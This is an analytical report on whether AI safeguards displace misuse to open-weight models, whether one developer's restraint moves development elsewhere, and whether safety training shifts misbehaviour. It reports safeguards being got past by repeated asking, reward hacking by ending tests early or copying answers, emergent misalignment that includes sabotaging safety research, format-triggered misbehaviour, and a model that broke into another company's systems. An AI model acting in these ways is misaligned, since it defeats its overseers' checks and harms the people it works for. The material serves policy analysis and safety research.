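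Z.ai has since released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that it matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap therefore may not be shrinking, although two organisations using different tests can easily disagree by a couple of months.

These models also have weak safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed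 against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with the independent ones.

Switching models can save blocked users money. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A blocked user may not need an open-weight model. In 2026 a pilot benchmark tested 27 models, most of them open-weight, with requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave meaningful help. The two safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so openness alone did not determine how a model responded. But open weights do allow people to remove a model's safety training, and two models altered this way complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The benchmark made each request only once, so a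 persistent user would probably get more help from the unaltered models than these figures suggest.

### How a constant lag can go with rising harm

A steady gap of a few months may sound reassuring, but both sides of the gap are moving. The Decoder reported an estimate by Lyptus Research of how long a cyber task AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For the best models this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months. Because the lag equals one doubling, open-weight models can always handle tasks half as long. Starting from three hours, roughly where the best models stood in early 2026, the trend would look like this:

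| Months from start | Best closed models | Best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 5.7 | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 11.4 | 12 hours | 6 hours |

Suppose safeguards on closed models prevent 100 attacks, 80 of these move to open-weight models, and the harm of an attack is proportional to the length of task the model can handle. At the start, the safeguards prevent 300 units of harm directly and 120 units reappear, for a net gain of 180. After 11.4 months, they prevent 1,200 units and 480 reappear, for a net gain of 720. The safeguards still prevent a net 60% of the harm, but the harm that moves to open-weight models has quadrupled.

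The assumption about proportional harm is crude, and the trend may be faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI has since built harder simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, beat its hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model will do the same during 2027.

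Greater ability doesn't automatically produce more harm, however. GLM-5.3 is roughly as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, observed that more than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3, there was little public evidence that much had changed. In the follow-up, written at the end of October after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. But attacks can take months to come to light, so a few weeks with little sign of harm are weak evidence of safety.

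### An estimate for two kinds of user

Rough assumptions can show which quantities matter even without a measured displacement rate. Suppose safeguards prevent 100 units of harm by casual users, such as people who ask for help with a scam on impulse, and another 100 by a determined state group. Assume that no benefits spread to other users.

| Type of user | Displacement rate | Relative severity | Net harm prevented |
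|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 30% | 0.6 | 82 |
| State group, easy task | 95% | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| State group, very hard task | 95% | 0.5 | 52.5 |

For casual users, the result depends mainly on how many move. The net gain is 94 if only 10% do and 70 if half do, so even a weak obstacle is worthwhile against people who give up easily.

A state group almost always carries on after being blocked, so the safeguard's effect depends on how good the group's second choice is. Many models can write social media posts, so blocking one achieves little. For the most difficult hacking, an open-weight model may be much worse than the best closed one, and the safeguard can then prevent about half of the harm. This benefit lasts only until open-weight models are good enough for the task.

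Relative severity could also exceed one. OpenAI learned about the whole Chinese operation because one of its members kept using ChatGPT after the refusal. The same work would have left nothing for OpenAI to find if the group had done it on its own computers. If working unobserved let the group continue longer without interruption and raised relative severity to 1.2, the safeguard would cause a net loss of 14.

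The two kinds of user also differ in number and in how much harm they do. Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 casual acts that would each do one unit of harm, and ten state operations that would each do 100. At the rates in the first two rows of the table, about 31% of the blocked acts move elsewhere, but about 52% of the harm returns. A few determined users can cancel much of the benefit, as the minority of OxyContin users who switched to heroin did.

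### Stopping the model or stopping the attack

If determined users can always find another model, it may be better to defend whatever they attack. The essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote in 2024, argues that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. The text of a fraudulent email, for example, is usually harmless. The harm comes from the web page it links to, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any email a fraudster might use would have to refuse ordinary marketing too. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites don't have this problem, and they work equally well whether the fraudster used ChatGPT, DeepSeek or no AI.

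This is the argument's strongest point about displacement, because changing models doesn't help an attacker whose target is secure. Both documented cases fit. Social media platforms, not ChatGPT, removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi, and the automated attacks were stopped by the target systems' settings, not by DeepSeek.

Attackers can still change targets. When DeepSeek made no progress with one product, it looked for another that more organisations used. If only some organisations improve their security, the rest may suffer more attacks, as the older British cars without steering locks did. Defences at the point of attack prevent this kind of displacement only if they are widespread, and the essay concedes that they place a great burden on the rest of society.

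Uren draws a more drastic conclusion from the progress of open-weight models. He calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on security instead. He may well be right about cyber attacks in the long run, but a safeguard that only delays attackers can still be valuable if defenders use the delay. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos.

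Whether four months is long enough depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in a popular web browser after the fixes were public but before users had received them, for about $1,000 in computing costs.

The essay also concedes some points in favor of developers' safeguards. It accepts that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children. It considers monitoring much easier than building a model that refuses correctly, since an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the resulting attack. It also accepts that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter people.

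Blocking misuse at the model therefore works well against people who would not bother to look elsewhere, and it delays everyone else on the most difficult tasks. Of the two approaches, only security at the target is likely to make much difference against a state group that wants something many models can do.

### How to measure misuse displacement

Developers could start by measuring how many banned users come back to the same service. Anthropic already builds detectors for the habits of operators it has banned, including the man in Bangladesh. If it published how many operators it banned and how many it recognised again within, say, six months, outsiders could work out the minimum share who come back. The true share could be higher, because the count would miss offenders who changed their habits or used stolen keys.

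Shared records would extend this to other developers. Suppose one developer bans 1,000 accounts, and a second developer can match 120 of them to users active on its own service in the three months before the ban and 200 in the three months after. Some of the 80 additional users would have opened a second account even without the ban. If the number rises from 120 to 130 in a similar group that the first developer did not ban, the ban accounts for about 70 moves, or 7% of the banned accounts.

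The count before the ban matters because many offenders already use several models, as Unit 42's hacker did. The developers could match scrambled versions of phone numbers and payment details instead of the originals. They would still be sharing data about people whom one company had judged guilty without a trial, and some of those judgements will be wrong.

Matching can't find people who turn to an open-weight model on their own computer. It could find some of those who rent one, if the companies that host these models also kept records. *AI safety is not a model property* proposes requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

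Launching a safeguard at different times in different countries could reveal displacement to any model, because researchers would count the harm whichever model was used. A developer could introduce a safeguard against scams in ten randomly chosen countries in January and in ten others in July. Researchers would compare scam reports in the two groups during the first half of the year. If misuse of that developer's model fell sharply in the first ten countries but scam reports did not, scammers had probably found a substitute.

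Cross-border activity would make it harder to compare countries with and without the safeguard. Claude is not available in Iran, but Anthropic found Iranian propagandists who reached it using foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location. Scammers could do the same to appear to be in a country without the safeguard. Many also target victims abroad, so researchers would need to know where both the scammers and their victims were.

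The effect might also be too small to detect. If the model contributes to 2% of all scams and the safeguard stops half of those, scam reports fall by only 1% even with no displacement. The method would work best for a type of harm that depends heavily on one developer's model. It would be hard to defend for the most serious harms because some countries would go without the safeguard for six months, unless the developer needed that long to introduce it everywhere anyway.

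When a safeguard has to start everywhere on the same day, researchers could use the method that linked OxyContin's reformulation to heroin deaths. They would compare places where offenders had relied heavily on the newly protected model with places where offenders had mostly used other models. If misuse of the protected model dropped steeply but harm did not fall in the first group relative to the second, displacement would be a likely reason.

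Interviews would provide some of the information missing from the records, as they did in Jersey City. A convicted scammer could explain what he did after a chatbot refused his request, including whether he already had another model open.

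## AI developers and jurisdictions: does restraint in one place move development elsewhere?

If one developer delays a model, or one country makes development more expensive, others may build more. This would be the AI counterpart of carbon leakage, and it could happen through the same channels. Customers could switch to a less restricted rival, companies could invest abroad, and the chips and staff that one developer doesn't use could become cheaper for the rest. People often cite this risk as an argument against acting alone, but hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

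### Customers who switch to a rival

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives warned that American companies were building Chinese open-weight models into their products. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, used such models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. This would be leakage if safety rules had made American models less attractive and so moved business to China.

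The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the trend to low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. American developers therefore face a close substitute, and could lose customers to it if they made their own models much more restrictive. But that doesn't mean safety rules caused anyone to switch. A food delivery company, for example, probably makes few requests that a safeguard would block.

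Safeguards could still drive customers away by raising prices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models during training and testing takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If safeguards also added about 20% to what customers pay, which is a crude assumption, dropping all of them would cut the cost of AISI's long network simulation with Claude Opus from about $85 to $71. That would close about a third of the price gap with GLM-5.2 and a sixth of the gap with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

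Customisation is harder to separate from safety. A company that tests its clients' security may need a model to write working attacks, and "customisation" could include removing the model's refusals to do so. Researchers could compare such companies with those whose work rarely triggers a refusal, before and after an American developer tightens its safeguards. If the security companies then moved to Chinese models in greater numbers, the safeguards would be a likely cause.

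Even then, mostly ordinary business would move. A chatbot that handles late deliveries does little harm no matter who built it, so relative severity is close to zero. The revenue could matter more if it pays for a less careful developer's next model.

### Companies that might move abroad

Regulatory arbitrage means exploiting differences between countries' rules, for example by moving operations to the most permissive country. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule and each company decides whether to comply or evade it. If companies evade the rule, the government can extend its enforcement, perhaps beyond its borders, or tolerate the evasion. Companies can also leave the market. They are more likely to comply when evasion costs more, or when they fear that evading one rule will bring a harsher one.

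Governments also compete for investment. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several earlier safety measures, may have invited companies to shift operations to the United States. Their model helps identify who has an incentive to move, but it doesn't estimate how many have. Their examples of withdrawal also differ from relocation. When Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, Europeans lost access to a product, but the companies didn't have to move its development elsewhere.

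An AI developer would find it much harder to leave the United States than to move there. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop a leading developer from leaving without congressional approval. American export controls cover AI chips, even when a company ships its own chips abroad. Emergency economic powers would let the president block the foreign transactions that a move requires, including transfers of money and model weights.

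A leading developer would struggle to move its chips abroad secretly, because it would need to move millions and smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. At 5,000 chips a batch, one million chips would take 200 shipments. A company that left its chips behind would have trouble buying new ones, because the US government could threaten the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. The company would also lose access to American banks and investors.

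This is a strong argument against a sudden departure but a weaker one against gradual investment abroad, although Redwood Research expects a backlash against that too. The carbon studies found the clearest signs of leakage in where companies built new plants, and a developer can likewise build its next data centre in another country while keeping its headquarters in California. The Biden administration issued a rule to keep at least half of companies' computing in the United States, but it is no longer in force.

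The argument also doesn't apply to rivals already abroad. If American rules slowed American developers and a Chinese developer expanded to serve their customers, development would have moved without any company relocating. To detect either kind of shift, researchers would need to know where developers put new data centres and research staff before and after a law took effect. They could compare developers just above the law's size threshold with those just below it.

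### Avoiding a rule without leaving

A company may be able to avoid a rule without relocating, by restructuring its products so that the rule no longer covers them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this is a general failing of risk-based AI rules, which put the heaviest obligations on the uses that regulators consider most dangerous. In his hypothetical example, a regulator requires bias audits for high-risk hiring software, and companies respond by splitting one program into several, such as a filter, a recommendation tool and a review step, none of which counts as high-risk. Each part passes its checks, but the combined system still discriminates.

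The mechanism is plausible, but Paz illustrates it with a scenario rather than measuring it. He says the pattern has occurred repeatedly but gives no documented case. He also says that harm can be hidden when compliance looks good, which resembles Barr and Pease's point that no study can rule out total displacement. The warning is fair, but it provides no basis for estimating how much of the harm has moved.

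Paz's hiring example would be quite easy to test. Researchers could send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, before and after the rule, and compare how often each group gets an interview. This would measure discrimination by the whole hiring process, however many programs it contained. If the gap in interview rates stayed the same while fewer programs were classed as high-risk, that would support Paz's claim.

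### Chips, staff and ideas

Restraint by a large developer could help its rivals by leaving more chips for them. As in fuel markets, the size of this effect depends on how much producers cut output when the price falls. If chip factories sell everything they can make even when the price falls slightly, other buyers take every chip that the developer gives up.

But many of those buyers would not be training dangerous models. If a chip goes to a weather service, computing is displaced but almost no risk is. Carbon leakage through this channel is simpler, because a barrel of oil emits about the same amount whoever burns it.

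OpenAI gave a small example of restraint in August 2026, when it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, had shown signs of critical hacking ability. When OpenAI announced the slowdown, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

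There is no sign that this sent chips to rivals, and little reason to expect it, since OpenAI presumably kept its chips and used some for the smaller training runs and safety tests it ran in the meantime. A cancelled order for a new data centre would be a better test, because researchers could check whether the price of renting chips fell and who took the extra capacity. To see whether staff moved, they could compare the number of people who left the cautious developer for its competitors with the number in earlier months.

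Only the extra progress that a pause causes counts as displacement. A rival that catches up during a pause might have done so anyway. OpenAI expects advanced hacking abilities to spread quickly from a few American companies to others as techniques become known. Similarly, Colombian coca was already expanding before the air campaign over Peru intensified, so some of its later growth might have happened without the campaign.

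Restraint could even slow rivals down. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a developer that withholds a model also keeps rivals from copying it. This would be the AI equivalent of negative leakage. The effect should be strongest when the cautious developer is well ahead, and disappear when others can make the same advances on their own.

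### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have planned for leakage in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to require weaker safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

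The clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The reasoning behind the clause is sound if most blocked users can get the same help from the rival. It becomes a problem when several developers reason this way. Suppose six developers each receive 100 harmful requests. Five of them block 90 each, and the sixth blocks 40. Suppose also that 80% of the people blocked by the five then try the sixth, which helps 60% of them. In total, 326 requests succeed.

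| Careful developers that relax to blocking 50 requests | Requests that succeed | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | – |
| One | 347 | 6% |
| All five | 430 | 32% |

Each developer might think its own 6% is too small to matter, and each would still be stricter than the sixth developer, but together they would raise the total by almost a third. OpenAI's conditions would prevent this only if each developer considered what the others were likely to do next.

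Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this approach in a February 2026 rewrite. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

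Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Only part of this argument is about displacement. If rivals carry on exactly as before, no development has moved to them. Their work makes the pause less useful, because most of the danger remains, but it doesn't make the pause harmful.

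Displacement alone would make a pause harmful only if m × s exceeded one in the formula for net harm. If the rivals' work is twice as dangerous, they would have to replace more than half of the development that the pause prevents. Lost safety research could lower that threshold by an amount that is hard to estimate. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. It has a commercial interest in the argument, like a steelmaker asking for free emissions permits.

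Anthropic's policy also commits it to extra caution in some situations that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic has not promised to delay, but it says it would strongly consider a pause.

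These policies resemble the free permits that the EU gives to factories, because both ease the burden of restraint on a company so that it won't lose business to less restrained competitors. But a factory with free permits still gains by emitting less, and the cap still limits total emissions. A developer that weakens a safeguard gives up the protection itself, and no cap limits the total risk. The EU also uses published figures on trade and emissions to decide which factories qualify, whereas a developer judges for itself, often with little information, whether its rivals are careless enough to justify weakening a safeguard.

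Agreements that cover more developers would reduce the need for such clauses, just as forecast carbon leakage falls when a policy covers more of the world's emissions. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in September 2026 that a coordinated plan might come soon. In November the company proposed a starting point for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic goes further in one respect by recommending, in its policy, that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

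### Rules for every model sold in a market

A government can also apply its rules to foreign developers. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a French company that moved to Texas would still be covered if it kept offering its models in the EU. The carbon border charge works the same way.

The AI rule reaches further than the border charge in one way. A foreign steelmaker can reduce the charge by sending Europe only the steel from its clean plant. A developer that sells a single model worldwide cannot do the equivalent, because every customer gets the same model. If the EU requires safety tests before that model goes on sale, customers in Brazil benefit from them too.

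The developer could make a separate European version. If European sales earn it $200 million a year, testing its worldwide model to EU standards would cost $30 million, and a separate version would cost $50 million, it would test the worldwide model. If the EU instead required restrictions, and applying them worldwide would lose the developer $120 million of sales in other countries, the separate version would be cheaper. If both options cost more than $200 million, the developer would leave Europe. Rules about testing and security should therefore spread more easily than rules that make a model less useful.

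A border charge also rises with the amount of steel sold, but much of the cost of complying with AI rules is the same however many customers a developer has. Developers might therefore stay out of a small country that copied the EU's rules.

Market rules have other gaps. Someone in Europe can download an open-weight model from abroad even if its developer ignores EU law. A developer can also use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and a rule tied to sales may not apply until then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European requirements, covers models in internal use only in some cases. Like the carbon border charge, rules on sales also don't stop chips from becoming cheaper for developers that never enter the market.

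### A cap on computing

The most literal use of the carbon analogy would be a cap on the computing that developers use to train the most powerful models. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes tradable permits weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier based on its safeguards. For a training run of 100 units of computing, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.7 would need 70 permits, while a careless one with 1.5 would need 150.

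Such a system would create a waterbed effect. Suppose the careful developer decides that its run is too dangerous and sells its 70 permits. The careless one can use them for about 47 units of computing. Less computing takes place, but if the multipliers measure risk accurately, the total risk does not change. It would fall only if the careful developer left its permits unused or the regulator cancelled them.

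Christoph warns against taking the comparison too far. He points out that computing is not itself a harm, and that developers might split a large training run into smaller ones to stay under the threshold, the same tactic as in Paz's hiring example. Regulators could also issue too many permits, as the EU did at first, or use the monitoring to watch private companies.

A cap on computing would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms allow developers to train a stronger model with the same computing, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage next year as it does today. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap just to hold capabilities steady. If only some countries took part, training runs could also move to the others, which is the leakage that the permits were supposed to avoid.

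### When restraint spreads

Lancieri and colleagues call the worldwide adoption of one jurisdiction's rules the "Brussels effect", and give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C everywhere after the EU required it. They doubt that the same will happen with AI, because governments see it as a matter of national security and industrial policy. They expect countries to insist on their own rules in areas such as data and computing, and to cooperate only when they benefit. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off in which similar rules everywhere leave less room for arbitrage but are hard for countries with different interests to agree on.

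One early sign of convergence is that OpenAI uses a single document to explain how it meets both California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The two sets of rules could be pushing OpenAI towards one worldwide standard, or one document could just be less work to write than two. Better evidence would be a safeguard that OpenAI introduced because of a European rule and then extended to customers in countries without such a rule.

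Restraint has also spread from companies to governments. GovAI reports that developers' voluntary safety frameworks were a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. Anthropic's policy was one of the earliest, and the company intended others to draw on it. Legislators might have passed similar laws without these frameworks, but they would have had less to copy. A developer that considers only the customers it might lose will miss this effect, which could be larger than the leakage and takes years to appear.

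## Misalignment: does training against one behaviour produce another?

Burglars, coca farmers and people whom a chatbot refuses can all look for another way to get what they want. Training a model out of a bad behaviour involves no offender who could choose a new target, but it can still change the model's other behaviours, for better or worse. During training, a program called an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, step by step so that its answers score better. The same parameters produce the model's answers on every subject, so adjusting them to correct one behaviour can affect others.

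For example, if a model agrees too readily with users, a developer might train it on conversations in which it contradicts them. The model could learn to check facts, which would improve its medical advice as well. It could also learn to be contrary and dispute users even when they are right. The conversations are consistent with both lessons, so the result depends partly on what the model had learned before.

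The formula for net harm still works if m counts any new harm the training causes elsewhere, even though no offender has moved. The analogy with offenders is closer for a trained model that acts as an agent, because it can try another route when one is blocked.

### Which conditions still have a counterpart

Three of the six conditions that affect displacement have some counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and the optimiser strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward corresponds to a lasting motive, because it remains available for as long as training continues. A close substitute is another way to earn the same reward. The difficulty of moving corresponds to how rarely the model tries that other way by chance, because the optimiser can't strengthen something the model never does.

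Reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended, shows how training against one behaviour could produce another. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave a model coding exercises that it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. If they had blocked only the early exits, the model could still have earned full marks by copying answers. For comparison, they also trained models on a version with every loophole closed.

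The other three conditions have no obvious counterpart in training. No replacement supplier steps in, nothing holds the total amount of misbehaviour constant, and uncertainty about how far a correction reaches doesn't deter an optimiser. Good behaviour can still spread to situations the training didn't cover, but this happens because what the model learned also applies there, rather than through deterrence.

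Much safety training uses examples of good answers instead of a reward. With no reward to reinforce a substitute behaviour, any harm that appears elsewhere is a side effect of the training.

### Defences that make other risks worse

Side effects of this kind are common in small models. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, tested 14 models with one of 12 defences against harmful content, social bias or leaks of private data. They compared each model with the version that lacked the defence, on nine measures of risk. The defences against bias had the most consistent side effects:

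| Model and defence against bias | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Private data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, edited parameters | +72% | +20% | +21% |
| Llama 2 13B, edited parameters | +62% | +16% | +18% |
| Mistral, trained on preferred answers | +9% | +10% | +71% |
| Mistral, trained on gender-balanced examples | +13% | +18% | +68% |

With the defences, the models answered more harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones. If they had only become less inclined to refuse, they would have refused fewer harmless requests, so they had probably become worse at telling the two kinds apart. This looks more like general damage than harm moving from one place to another.

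Defences against harmful content had more varied effects. One cut the rate at which a model complied with direct requests for private information by 83%, but leaks of email addresses from its training data rose by 3%. A developer who tested only direct requests would have missed this rise, though it was small. Two of the five defences in this group also reduced errors in recognising stereotypes, by 31% and 26%.

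Meng and colleagues trace the conflicts to individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that affect two risks in opposite directions. For example, higher activity in a neuron might make biased answers less likely but leaks more likely. In most cases, the activity of these neurons changed in the direction that would explain the model's new behaviour, which supports the explanation but does not prove it.

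The percentages are relative, so they give little information about absolute risk. A 71% rise could mean that leaks went from 0.7% of attempts to 1.2%, or from 35% to 60%. The researchers repeated each test five times on the same trained model. These repeats show that the differences weren't chance variation in the answers, but they don't show that applying the same defence again would have the same side effects. The models were also small and are now old.

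Refusals on different topics can also depend on one another. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) removed Mistral-7B's and Qwen-7B's refusals on one topic and measured refusals on six others. They did this by making the models' usual refusals less likely, without showing the models any harmful answers.

How far the change spread depended on the topic targeted. Removing refusals on cybersecurity cut Mistral's refusal rate on that topic from 67% to 6%. The rate on a broader topic labelled safety fell from 94% to 64%, but the rate on bias barely changed. Removing refusals on safety instead cut the rate on bias from 96.5% to 39.5% and the rate on cybersecurity from 67% to 10%. Inside the model, requests about safety resembled those on all the other topics, while requests about cybersecurity mainly resembled those about safety. These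 similarities fit how far each change spread, but comparing two interventions can't establish a rule.

The experiment removed a safeguard, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a developer adds one. If refusals on different topics depend on the same mechanism, training a model to refuse on one topic should make it refuse more on related topics. Extra refusals of harmful requests would be a diffusion of benefits, but others would block harmless requests. The results for Qwen give this some support, since it refused 51.5% of harmless test requests at first but only 10.5% after losing its refusals on safety.

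Mushtaq and colleagues limited the damage by adding examples of refusals on the other topics to the training data. Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity then recovered fully, but those on bias reached only 56.5%. With a different method, which trained the model on harmful answers, refusals on bias returned almost to their original level. Developers may therefore be able to avoid many side effects, but they have to know which topics to protect.

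### Safety instructions that backfire in some languages

A safety measure can also reduce harm in one setting and increase it in another. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran 1,584 simulations of group conversations between AI agents in 16 languages. The first experiment varied how many of a group's ten agents had instructions to behave safely. Increasing that number lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese.

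The simulated agents produced caring language about the group while the group could be suppressing dissent. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, compares this to men who learn in therapy to speak fluently about remorse but don't change how they act.

The English result is stronger than the Japanese one because it held in three families of models, whereas the Japanese reversal depended on the model. A rise as large as the Japanese one would occur by chance about 4% of the time. In a larger experiment, eight languages showed the intended effect. The other eight showed either a harmful effect or none, though these are quite different outcomes to group together.

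The study doesn't test training, because the instructions were part of the agents' prompts. Harm also didn't move from English to Japanese, since the English instructions didn't affect the Japanese conversations. The finding is about whether a safeguard works in a new setting. A developer who tested the instructions only in English would have been wrong about their effect in some other languages.

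### How misconduct spreads, and how reframing can limit it

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

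OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model that is strongest when it processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on bad examples strengthened the pattern. When researchers turned it up directly, the model misbehaved, and when they turned it down in models that were already misaligned, misbehaviour decreased. Apparently the training had taught the model wrong facts about cars and also made it more like a character who gives bad advice on purpose.

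Reward hacking can have the same effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained models on Anthropic's coding exercises. Jose and Stastny recount that models that learned to cheat on the exercises also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the models varied safety training, and reframing the cheating as acceptable.

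In a technique called inoculation prompting, the researchers added an instruction during training that told the model cheating was fine in this exercise. The model still learned to cheat but didn't go on to other misconduct. The technique therefore does almost nothing to reduce cheating directly, and all of its benefit is in other behaviour. The nearest equivalent in criminal justice might be to legalise a minor offence so that people who commit it don't come to see themselves as criminals.

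Jose and Stastny got the same result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on 103 coding problems. Without reframing, the five models that learned to cheat had average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With reframing, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from reframing in other open models. But misalignment was rare in their models and the margins of error were fairly wide, so their result is weak evidence either way.

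Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the idea in advance, in case a developer can't control later training. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix faults. Afterwards the model's outputs praised reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet when it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of any model trained without the documents. A model's stated views can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

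### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Remedies for emergent misalignment can leave some of it in situations that developers don't test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and code with hidden security flaws. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested answers in a format resembling code, 25% were misaligned.

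The flawed code had caused most of the misbehaviour, and the ordinary conversations removed it only in some contexts, much as a patrol can clear the main road and leave the side streets as they were. The result resembles displacement, but most of the misbehaviour hadn't moved. Dubiński and colleagues report that the remedies they studied often reduced misbehaviour in the code-like contexts too. After GPT-4o was trained on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, misaligned answers fell to 0.41% even with the code-like format.

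Reframing did make one behaviour more common when the reframing instruction was repeated after training. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time if the question used the same unusual format as the training data. Reframing during training brought this close to zero in most runs, but when the reframing instruction itself appeared in a later conversation, the model called itself Hitler almost every time.

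If that instruction appeared in 1% of such conversations, the overall rate would still fall from 31% to about 1%. Reframing would do more harm than good only if the instruction appeared in more than 31% of them. However, similar instructions, and even ones with the opposite meaning, also triggered the behaviour in some of the models. A second wording of the reframing instruction worked better, with only very similar prompts triggering the behaviour.

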